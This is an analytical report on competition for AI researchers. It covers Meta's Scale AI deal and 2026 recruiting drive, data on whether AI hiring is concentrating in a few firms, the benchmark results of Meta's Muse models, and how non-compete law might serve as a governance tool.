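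It is hard to say how many customers Scale AI lost because of its deal with Meta. OpenAI said at the time that it had already been reducing its work with Scale AI before Meta invested, so part of the loss may have happened anyway. Google's departure is easier to attribute to the deal, because it came so quickly and Google had been the largest customer.

Meta probably did not want to damage its competitors' data supply. Its payment valued Scale AI at about $29 billion, and it owned nearly half of the company when the best customers left. A firm that valued the business would have tried to keep it neutral between AI developers. The payment makes more sense as the price of hiring Wang and a few colleagues, with a stake in a data supplier included. On that reading, the harm to Scale AI's customers and staff was a side effect.

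### What frontier developers bought in 2026

Frontier developers also bought companies outright, and these purchases had little to do with competing model developers. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws, and Astral, which makes popular tools for Python programmers. Both purchases support its coding and business products. In April it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, which gave it an audience.

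Anthropic's acquisitions were similar in size. In February it bought Vercept, a Seattle start-up whose software could operate a computer for its user, and in April it bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, for a reported $400 million. The second purchase fits the interest in biology that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described in public, and Kahn thinks Anthropic hired Jumper for the same reason. Both the purchase and the hire added expertise in a field where Anthropic had little.

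Meta bought Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another, in March 2026, and its founders joined Meta's AI laboratory.

None of these companies trained frontier models, so the purchases removed no direct rivals. The Astral purchase could still have caused the same problem as the Scale AI deal, since programmers at OpenAI's competitors use Astral's tools. But those tools are open source. Programmers can run them without sending data to OpenAI, and anyone can copy the code and maintain a separate version if OpenAI neglects it. Scale AI's customers had to hand over their data to use its service.

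In the last days of 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a company with Chinese roots that made a general-purpose AI agent using other developers' models. It was Meta's largest recent purchase of this kind. The Information's *Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI* (2026) reports that by June the Chinese government was forcing Meta to undo the deal.

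## Whether expertise is gathering in fewer firms

Most AI staff who change employers do so without any deal between the two companies, so they don't appear in records of deals. But many post their job histories on LinkedIn and similar sites, and academics and data companies have used these histories to work out whether AI staff are ending up at fewer firms. The answer depends on which firms and years they look at.

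### Job moves from 2010 to 2022

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace how AI staff moved between companies. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms, such as "machine learning" or "neural network". They recorded an AI move when someone left an AI job at one company for any job at another, and kept only moves between publicly listed companies based in the same region (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

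The 10% of hiring companies that took on the most AI staff made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Li and colleagues also found that the Gini coefficient for AI hiring, a measure of inequality, rose from 0.602 to 0.785 over the same period. It is 0 when every company hires the same number of people and close to 1 when a single company hires nearly everyone. It equals the average difference between companies' hires divided by twice the average number of hires. If four companies hire 1, 1, 1 and 7 people, the average is 2.5 hires and the average difference, counting each company's zero difference from itself, is 2.25, so the Gini coefficient is 2.25 / 5 = 0.45.

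That is a big rise, but AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth accounted for about 83% throughout and the Gini coefficient stayed near 0.885. Large companies hire more people of every kind, so AI hiring may simply have become more like other hiring.

Small numbers probably explain part of the rise too. Companies with AI jobs hired, on average, only 1.65 people a year from AI jobs elsewhere, compared with about 156 from other work. When hires are that rare, most companies that hire anyone hire just one or two people, so the distribution looks equal. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight companies received any AI staff and all eight received the same number, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. As AI jobs multiplied, the number of AI staff each company hired could vary more.

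About 2,255 American companies exchanged AI staff in 2022, so the top tenth includes up to 225 companies. Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase were among the ten most central to these exchanges. So the study shows AI staff gathering at large employers, very few of which train frontier models.

Li and colleagues also tested for preferential attachment, the tendency of those who already have a lot to get more. They assumed that a company's chance of making the next hire is proportional to its past hires raised to a power, α. If α is 1, a company with ten times as many past hires as another is ten times as likely to make the next one. If α is above 1, it is more than ten times as likely, and its lead tends to grow. They estimated α at 1.046 for American AI hiring, which would make the larger company about 11 times as likely to make the next hire, and at 0.965 for other American hiring,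 which would make it about 9 times as likely.

The difference is modest, and it doesn't show that past hiring causes future hiring. A company that pays well every year will keep hiring many people, and the method can't distinguish this from an advantage that grows as the company hires.

But the leading companies changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies using PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. In an average year, 72.6% of the top tenth of American companies kept their place in the AI ranking, compared with 90.5% in the ranking for other work. In Southeast Asia, only 32.0% kept their place in the AI ranking. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because a company that receives one or two AI staff a year can drop out by hiring one fewer. Noise is much less likely to explain changes among Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft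 and Apple, which led the American ranking in 2022.

Companies whose score was one standard deviation higher were worth about 2.3% more the following year, after adjusting for staff numbers, assets and cash. Li and colleagues also followed 136 companies whose ranking had jumped, which were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that hadn't jumped. This fits the idea that recruits bring valuable know-how from leading firms. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that investors and recruits may both have spotted the same promising companies. The evidence for higher profits was also weaker than the evidence for higher valuations.

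The study provides little direct evidence about frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, and the series ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, because records of later job moves are less complete.

### The leading developers since 2022

Zeki Data, a British data company, has more recent figures, which Nolan reported in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten AI companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, interns or non-technical employees.

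Leaving out non-technical staff matters because frontier developers now employ many of them. SignalFire (2026) found that recruitment, finance and legal staff together made up about a sixth of employees at six AI laboratories. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that openings for people who sell AI products and bring them to market were increasing quickly.

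In an earlier report, SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it benefits if working at a start-up looks attractive. The table compares its figures with Zeki's.

| Company | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
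|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not published | 64%, whole company |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 78% |

Google DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The latest figure may change, because Zeki compiled it before the third quarter of 2026 ended.

Anthropic's ratio of 22 compares only the people it hires with the people it loses, so it doesn't show whether expertise is gathering at one company. Suppose a company with 100 researchers hires 220 and loses 10 in a year, while a company with 5,000 hires 1,000 and loses 500. The smaller company has a ratio of 22 and the larger one a ratio of 2, but researchers become less concentrated, because the larger company's share of the combined staff falls from 98% to 95%.

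The ratio is linked to growth by a simple formula:

g = d(r − 1)

where g is the year's growth, d is the share of the staff at the start of the year who leave, and r is the number of arrivals per departure. At Anthropic, growth of 152% and a ratio of 22 imply that d is about 7%. At OpenAI, growth of 97% and a ratio of 5.7 imply about 21%. These are rough figures, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. For comparison, SignalFire's 2026 report put the rate at about 9% a year for engineers at 12 large American technology companies. So Anthropic's high ratio comes mostly from hiring very fast and only partly from losing few people.

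SignalFire's retention figures fit the same pattern. Keeping 80% of recruits for two years means losing about 11% a year, and keeping 67% means losing about 18%. But according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic employees in this comparison joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. If there were 300 such employees, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the two-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind would mean very little.

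Another SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), put engineering hires at only two to three times departures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which agrees with Zeki's figures only for Meta. If Anthropic had hired three people for each one who left, growing by 152% in a year would have meant losing 76% of its staff, which is hard to believe of a company that kept 80% of its recruits for two years. SignalFire counted all kinds of engineers, and Anthropic's engineering staff may have grown more slowly than its research staff. Even so, Zeki's figure of 22 hires per departure is easier to believe.

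SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Differences in company size could explain part of this. If one company has five times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, five will move to the smaller company for every one who moves the other way. SignalFire accepts that some of the gap with DeepMind is to be expected, because DeepMind's team is larger and longer-serving.

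### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared shares. Ten equal firms score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a single firm employing everyone scores 1. Zeki's published figures give a total for the ten companies but no headcount for each one, so they aren't enough to calculate the index.

The growth rates Zeki reported give some idea of how the index may have moved. As an example with invented starting numbers, if Google DeepMind had 1,500 research and engineering staff in 2022, OpenAI 200 and Anthropic 50, then after four years at those rates they would have about 3,900, 3,000 and 2,000. The index for the three would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.36, close to the minimum of 0.33, which would mean staff were split equally. After another three years at the same rates, it would be back up to 0.41, and Anthropic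 would employ half the total.

The evidence is better for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which Zeki treats as one region. Google DeepMind made 49% of hires in research and advanced engineering there in 2022–23 and 18.6% in 2025–26, so its contribution to the index for hiring fell from 0.24 to 0.03. Other companies could have offset this only by becoming very dominant themselves, for example if two of them each made a third of the hires. Nolan's article names Mistral and Anthropic as the main gainers, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also mentions Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Because several companies shared the gains, hiring in the region has very likely become less concentrated.

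Worldwide, 25% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These moves shift expertise among the leading developers rather than to new ones. But every company in the table, including Google DeepMind, took on more people than it lost. They can't all have done that by hiring from one another, so as a group they probably drew people from elsewhere.

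### Why people left Google DeepMind

Three current and two former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise in value when the companies went public. The employees also described poor morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race.

Zeki's researchers gave tighter rules on publishing as another reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers on generative AI. Researchers there found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing. One former engineer said people who had joined a research laboratory were "suddenly" "asked to build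 products for Google."

The decline in Google DeepMind's ratio coincided with the new rules, but this is weak evidence that the rules caused it. The decline began from a peak in 2023, and several other things went wrong over the same period. Anthropic and OpenAI, where 39% of the leavers went, are also not very open about their own methods. The rules may still have mattered, because researchers who can't publish freely have less reason to turn down a better-paid job at a rival.

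Some of the reported losses are smaller than they sound. Zeki described a net loss for DeepMind in large language models and multimodal systems because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of recruits. But if DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, it lost 19 of these specialists for every 100 departures and gained 31 from the 200 arrivals. Their share of the staff may have fallen while their number rose. Their number would have fallen only if DeepMind had hired fewer than about 1.2 people for each leaver.

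Zeki also found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left. The paper came out in 2021, and at a departure rate of 9% a year, about 11 would have left within five years anyway. The loss is serious more because of who left, especially Jumper, than because of how many did.

### From universities to companies

Most people who can do AI research work outside the ten companies, many of them at universities. Zeki's data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* include about 523,000 leading AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not counting China. Even if that count included all 20,900 people at the ten companies, they would make up only about 4% of it.

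When Google started its Google Brain laboratory in 2011, AI expertise was concentrated in universities, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Companies now build most notable models. Epoch AI lists models as notable if they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are often cited. Of the 95 models from 2025 on its list, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one.

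OpenAI made 19 of the models on the list, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. The HHI for all organisations on the list is about 0.09, the same as for 11 developers with equal shares. That is fairly spread out, but the index counts a small specialised model the same as a frontier model.

These figures show where people build models, and only indirectly where researchers work. Universities still wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11.5% from companies. In the United States, companies wrote about a quarter. The number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Company secrecy is a more likely explanation than the best researchers going back to universities, because companies were building more of the notable models over the same period. When companies publish less, it is harder to tell from papers who works for them.

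No current count of researchers moving from universities to companies is available, but there are figures for new graduates entering technology jobs. SignalFire estimated in its 2026 report that hiring of new graduates and other beginners had fallen since 2019 by about 65% at large technology companies and about 76% at early-stage start-ups. The 2025 graduates of the best American computer science programmes were twice as likely to call themselves founders as the 2022 graduates. Few of these graduates would have gone on to build frontier models. But people learn much of the know-how behind such models by doing the work, so if large companies train fewer beginners, the supply of experienced people will grow more slowly and companies will compete harder for them.

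### How far the counts support each view

All these counts use job titles or descriptions as a substitute for skill. Li and colleagues' list of AI terms includes "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "fraud detection", so it covers many people who have never trained a model. Zeki's categories are narrower, but a new research engineer still counts as much as Noam Shazeer.

Some staff also hide their public profiles or update them late, and Zeki accepts that it may have undercounted. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was keeping some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months while still paying them. These researchers could have kept listing DeepMind as their employer long after they stopped working there, which would make departures from DeepMind look fewer than they were.

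These datasets also mostly miss Chinese companies. Li and colleagues left them out, and Zeki identifies authors and inventors only outside China. The gap matters because dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, which is some of the best evidence that expertise has spread.

The figures give little evidence that large firms gain control by buying teams. Google made licence-and-hire deals with Character.AI, Windsurf and Hume AI between 2024 and 2026, yet Google DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures and its share of European hiring both fell. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were start-ups until recently, grew fastest. The figures don't rule out hoarding of particular teams, because the published counts don't separate people who arrived through deals from ordinary recruits.

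The view that researchers follow computing power and money fits the evidence better, mostly because of the money. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but more people left DeepMind for Anthropic than for any other company. Anthropic could offer shares in a fast-growing company that was about to go public, which DeepMind couldn't match.

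Three in five of the people who left DeepMind went to companies that could already build frontier AI or, in Meta's case, were already spending heavily to be able to. This counts against the view that people who leave spread the ability to build. Nolan's 2026 article doesn't break down where the other two in five went. Hurd said that unusually many people were leaving to start their own companies and taking friends with them. If he is right, these departures matter most to the dispersal view.

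## Whether a firm can buy its way to the frontier: Meta since 2025

About a fifth of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta, which had been recruiting on an unusual scale for more than a year. Meta already had plenty of chips and money, but its models had fallen behind. If a company in that position catches up after hiring heavily, it was probably short of the right people. Meta changed other things at the same time, so this is only a rough test, though it is the best available.

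### Meta's position after Llama 4

Meta's open Llama models were once close to the best. Llama 3.1 ranked fifth on Arena in July 2024, but no Meta model was in the top five in July 2025, according to the bank MUFG (2026).

Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, was a disappointment. Its two models, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had entered Arena with a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, which came second, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Meta also delayed a larger model, Behemoth.

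A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation. Zuckerberg had set a goal of about 600,000 H100 equivalents across the company by the end of 2024, more than most developers could get. In June 2025 Meta took its 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang. At the end of that month Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, would lead its work on products.

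### Who came and what Meta offered

Zuckerberg's announcement named 11 other recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI start-up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers by August, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. So most of the know-how Meta bought came from companies already at the frontier.

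Meta has confirmed very little about what it paid. Susan Li, its finance chief, told investors in July 2025 that pay would be the second-largest cause of cost growth in 2026, partly because of technical recruits. A company filing put the median Meta employee's pay for 2024 at about $417,000, but neither statement shows what any researcher received.

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people in senior roles could expect offers on that scale, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta with two colleagues, wrote that they had not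 received $100 million to sign.

The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had refused a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if the company's shares did extraordinarily well. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch later joined Meta, in October 2025, on terms that neither side published.

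Headline figures like these can be much larger than what people receive. Much of the pay is in shares that employees get only if they stay. Suppose a researcher is granted $200 million in shares, in equal quarterly instalments over four years, and leaves after 11 months. The researcher would have received three instalments, worth $37.5 million at the original share price. The total would be higher if the contract paid a lot up front, but the contracts are private.

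Most AI researchers earn far less than this. Thinking Machines' visa filings from early 2025 listed base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000 for technical staff. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average share-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is about 1.5% of the $100 million that Altman said Meta was offering.

Such offers make more sense when compared with the cost of chips. Suppose Meta paid 50 recruits an average of $100 million each over four years. That would cost $1.25 billion a year, while Meta spent roughly $72 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025. If half of that capital spending served frontier AI, the recruits would have to make it only about 3.5% more productive to pay for themselves, though it is hard to know in advance which 50 people could do that.

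### Who left within a year

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI within about a month. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, reportedly left for OpenAI after about seven months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch was leaving after 11 months and had delayed the move until Meta had successfully launched its Muse models and assistant.

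Meta dismissed some later recruits. In late June 2026 it hired specialists from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. About three months later it let staff from that group go. A company spokesman blamed a clash of working styles, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean news report.

These departures aren't remarkable for a group this size. In Kim's census study, 12% of ordinary hires left within a year, which would be six of Meta's first 50 recruits. The press probably missed some departures, though, and nobody has published a full count. Meta also kept recruiting. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz joined in August 2026, after returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines earlier that year.

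### What Meta's models scored

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, on 8 April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement. Unlike Llama, it was not open-weight. New versions followed in July, August and September. The larger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full came out in October, the latter only for subscribers to Meta's coding tool.

The table gives Intelligence Index scores. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the September scores from Artificial Analysis' September update of the index, and the October scores from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Meta's November score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Scores in different rows are not always comparable because the tests in the index changed.

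| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leading competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a higher-scoring model |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60; GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 first; GPT-6.2 Astra second, 62 |

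Until mid-October, Meta seemed to be catching up. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked it third among developers, ahead of SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. When Muse Wonder Full came out, only Anthropic had a higher-scoring model.

Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests and based most of the index on private questions or answers. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while Muse Wonder Full could have scored no more than 50, because the five models above 50 all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap between the two models moved by at least ten points in GPT-6 Astra's favor, though neither model had changed.

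One possible reason is that Meta had trained its models too closely on the kinds of tasks in public tests. Meta acknowledged the general problem when it announced Muse Wonder, and reported that Muse Wonder Full did better than the trend from Muse Spark 1.3 would predict on tasks that later training had not targeted. But this compares one Meta model with another, so it is little evidence of how either would do against Claude or GPT on unfamiliar tasks.

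Another possible reason is that the new index gives half its weight to science and general knowledge. Meta's smaller model, Muse Ember, answered only 21.1% of questions correctly on a factual test, the lowest score among the similarly capable models that Artificial Analysis compared. It scored low mostly because it declined to answer 64% of the questions. The index's weighting seems the more likely explanation, but Artificial Analysis did not publish a breakdown that would settle it.

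Meta's best results in November were on cost. Muse Ember scored 36 for $0.14 per task, about a third of what Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost for the same score. Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost $6.95 per task, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 55 for $1.27.

Meta did better in Arena's user rankings than on the index. Muse Spark 1.1 was fifth on Arena in MUFG's July 2026 list, the same place Llama 3.1 had held two years earlier, and Muse Wonder was fourth in late November. By either measure, Meta had returned to the group just behind the leaders, or close to it, but had not overtaken them.

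### How Meta's compute grew

Meta expanded its computing capacity while it was hiring. According to Epoch AI figures reported by longform.social, Meta had about 2.25 million H100 equivalents, the fourth most after Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If Meta met its goal of having 600,000 at the end of 2024, its compute nearly quadrupled in a year, growing slightly faster than the world's total. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about 1 million of Meta's H100 equivalents, slightly fewer than Anthropic used.

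No estimate exists yet for Meta's compute at the end of 2026, but it has clearly kept growing. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre it describes as gigawatt-scale. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, a full gigawatt would roughly match all the compute Meta's laboratory used at the end of 2025, and newer chips would provide more. Meta may not have been using a full gigawatt when it trained the model.

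### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic grew mainly by ordinary hiring. In July 2025, when Meta was approaching its staff, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not change its pay levels to match individual offers, because he thought it unfair to pay one person many times as much as an equally good colleague. Anthropic still lost very few people and now has the leading model. Its hiring was not cheap, though, because its staff owned shares in a company whose value was rising very fast. Those shares may have served the same purpose as Meta's cash.

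SpaceXAI is closer to the opposite of Meta, because it lost many of its founders but kept its chips. Elon Musk started it as xAI with 11 co-founders, and by February 2026 at least six of them had left, including Igor Babuschkin, Christian Szegedy, Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was, until SpaceX bought it, the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

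xAI's models did not get noticeably worse. The company had joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the top of the index in 2025, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). At the end of that year it had about 60% as much compute as Meta's laboratory. In July 2026 its Grok 4.5 scored 54, three points above Meta's model. SpaceXAI tied with OpenAI in August but was behind Meta again in September.

Meta and SpaceXAI have stayed close in 2026, though Meta should have pulled well ahead if famous researchers were all that mattered. SpaceXAI's case is good evidence that a developer can lose its founders and stay near the frontier. But founders are only a small part of a company's staff, and SpaceXAI kept recruiting, so its case is little evidence about whether a developer could stay there after losing most of its experienced engineers.

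### Why Meta has not taken the lead

Meta may have needed more time. *Life After Llama* says Meta saw Muse Spark as proof of a redesign on which it could build larger models, and Muse Wonder, the first of those, is only two months old. But lack of time could be used to excuse almost any result, and it will be much harder to believe if Meta is still a dozen points behind after another year with these people and chips.

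There is also some evidence of poor management. Meta split the new laboratory into four groups in August 2025, less than two months after creating it, and cut about 600 jobs there in October. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's original AI research laboratory, announced his departure in November. The reorganisation probably slowed the work, but Google's employees also complained about their managers in 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still topped the index for a few weeks from 28 October. Poor management may explain Llama 4 better than it explains what followed, because Meta had the chips to make a good model in 2025 but did not.

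Altman's explanation is culture. In a mid-2025 memo to OpenAI staff, he wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", meaning that people who believe in a company's purpose will do better work than people who came for money. He also predicted deep cultural problems at Meta. Altman was trying to stop his own employees from leaving, and he evidently did not rely on belief alone, since OpenAI gave many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses that August. Anthropic supports his theory better than OpenAI does. But Tulloch, who should have been a mercenary according to this theory, stayed until the launch.

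Star researchers may also matter less than their pay suggests. In the October index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, two points more than Muse Wonder, although all Chinese companies combined had about as much compute as Meta's laboratory. Moonshot may have saved effort by following approaches others had discovered, but Meta could have done that too.

The jump from 18 to 52 in a year suggests that the hiring helped. Part of the gain probably came from a change of method, because Llama 4 answered without the extended reasoning that Muse Spark and its competitors use, and part came from chips. But Meta already had money and chips before April 2025, so the new staff probably helped it recover, though they were not enough to put it in the lead.

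### How much one case can prove

Meta's experience shows that a rich company with plenty of chips cannot always buy its way to the top within 17 months. Another company might still do so if it chose better people, managed them better, or started from a stronger position.

It is impossible to tell how much the recruits achieved, because Meta replaced its leaders, enlarged its data centres and changed its training methods in the same period. Nobody knows how well the old team would have done with the new chips. Meta started hiring because Llama 4 had gone badly, and companies often recover somewhat after an unusually bad result whatever they do. Meta was fifth on Arena in both July 2024 and July 2026, so some of the recovery may have been a return to its usual place.

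## Limits on changing employer as a means of governance

Meta could recruit from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so quickly because little stopped their researchers from leaving. All three companies have large offices in California, where employers usually can't forbid people to join a competitor. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and one that wanted more control over who builds frontier AI might consider restricting job moves too. Employers outside California have long restricted job moves for their own reasons, so there is some evidence about how such restrictions work.

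### People compared with chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to regulate than the other things AI needs because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it) and countable, and because only a few suppliers make the most advanced chips. They rate researchers lower on all four properties.

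| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Low | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Medium | Medium |

A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it is hard to hide. Researchers are also fairly easy to find, since Zeki tracked 20,900 of them from public information. But a public profile gives only an employer and a job title, not what someone is working on or what they tell a friend at another company.

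A researcher who leaves a company keeps what she knows, even if her employer closes her accounts or a court orders her not to start a new job. This makes knowledge harder to control than chips, which their holder can disconnect.

Measuring researchers is the hardest part. Epoch AI can convert different chips into H100 equivalents because their speeds are published. The closest measure for scientists is citation counts, which Sastry and colleagues consider poor because they vary by field and favour older researchers. Citations are probably an even worse measure for frontier developers, whose staff publish less than they used to.

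One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The supply of potential AI researchers is less concentrated, because universities all over the world train them. Experience of a frontier training run is much scarcer, because only a few companies can offer it, so a government could deal with a handful of employers instead of thousands of individuals. A medium rating for supplier concentration therefore seems fair.

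Researchers score higher than algorithms on the first two properties. Once a technique is published, anyone can copy it. If only 200 employees of one company know it, it spreads about as fast as they change jobs or talk to outsiders. A limit on job moves is therefore an attempt to control unpublished know-how by restricting where the people who have it can work.

Restricting researchers can also wrong them, which is not a concern when a chip sits in a warehouse for a year. Sastry and colleagues think privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit the governance of talent to a few measures, some of them contentious, such as funding education and granting visas.

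### How employers slow departures

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving. A long notice period has a similar effect because the employee stays on the payroll for months after resigning. The employer may send her home for the whole period, which the British call garden leave. Finance and large technology companies in Britain often require notice of up to 18 months, according to Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*.

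Deferred equity, like the shares Meta offered its recruits, makes leaving expensive without forbidding it. A rich competitor can make up the loss, but a start-up can usually offer only its own shares, which may turn out to be worthless. Nolan reported that when Safe Superintelligence was recruiting OpenAI's staff, OpenAI also used this method, making counteroffers of more than $2 million in bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity.

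A company can also sue over trade secrets, which are valuable information it has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential. In 2017 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. Such suits work best when there are copied files to use as evidence. It is much harder to prove that someone used a remembered hunch about learning rates. Courts in some American states will bar a person from a job on the grounds that she could hardly avoid using her old employer's secrets in it, but California's courts have rejected that argument.

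Finally, employers can agree not to hire from one another. They need no contract with the employee, who may never find out. The agreements among Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others lasted from about 2005 to 2009 and were mostly promises not to approach one another's staff with job offers. The US Department of Justice sued in 2010, and the companies agreed to stop. About 64,000 technical employees then brought their own case, which led to a $415 million settlement, or about $6,500 per employee before lawyers' fees. If frontier developers agreed to stop hiring from one another today, they would risk the same kind of case, even if their real aim was to slow a race.

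### The law as it stands

California has refused to enforce almost all non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 it has treated them as void even when the employee signed elsewhere, though a foreign court may not agree. Most other states enforce them to some degree. Florida now permits clauses lasting four years, according to Insurance Journal's *Hedge Funds Get Jittery on Prospect of UK’s Noncompete Ban* (2025).

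In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to replace this patchwork of state laws with a near-total national ban on noncompete agreements. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, finding that the FTC had no authority to make it. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop their appeals, according to the FTC. Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson (2025) objected that the rule would have cancelled 30 million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all 50 states. The agency removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026 (Orrick, 2026). State law again determines whether noncompetes are enforceable, although the FTC still pursues individual employers, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

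Britain has no statute on non-compete clauses. Its courts enforce one only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length, scope and geographical area, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. Ministers worry that employees obey clauses that a court would refuse to enforce. A previous government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but left office without legislating, according to Blake Morgan.

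The current UK government put forward several options for reforming non-compete clauses in November 2025. White & Case's *UK government launches consultation on options for reform of non-compete clauses* lists a complete ban, a ban for employees earning below a threshold such as £125,140, and a ban below a threshold combined with a three-month limit above it. A ban only below £125,140 would not cover most frontier AI researchers, who earn far more.

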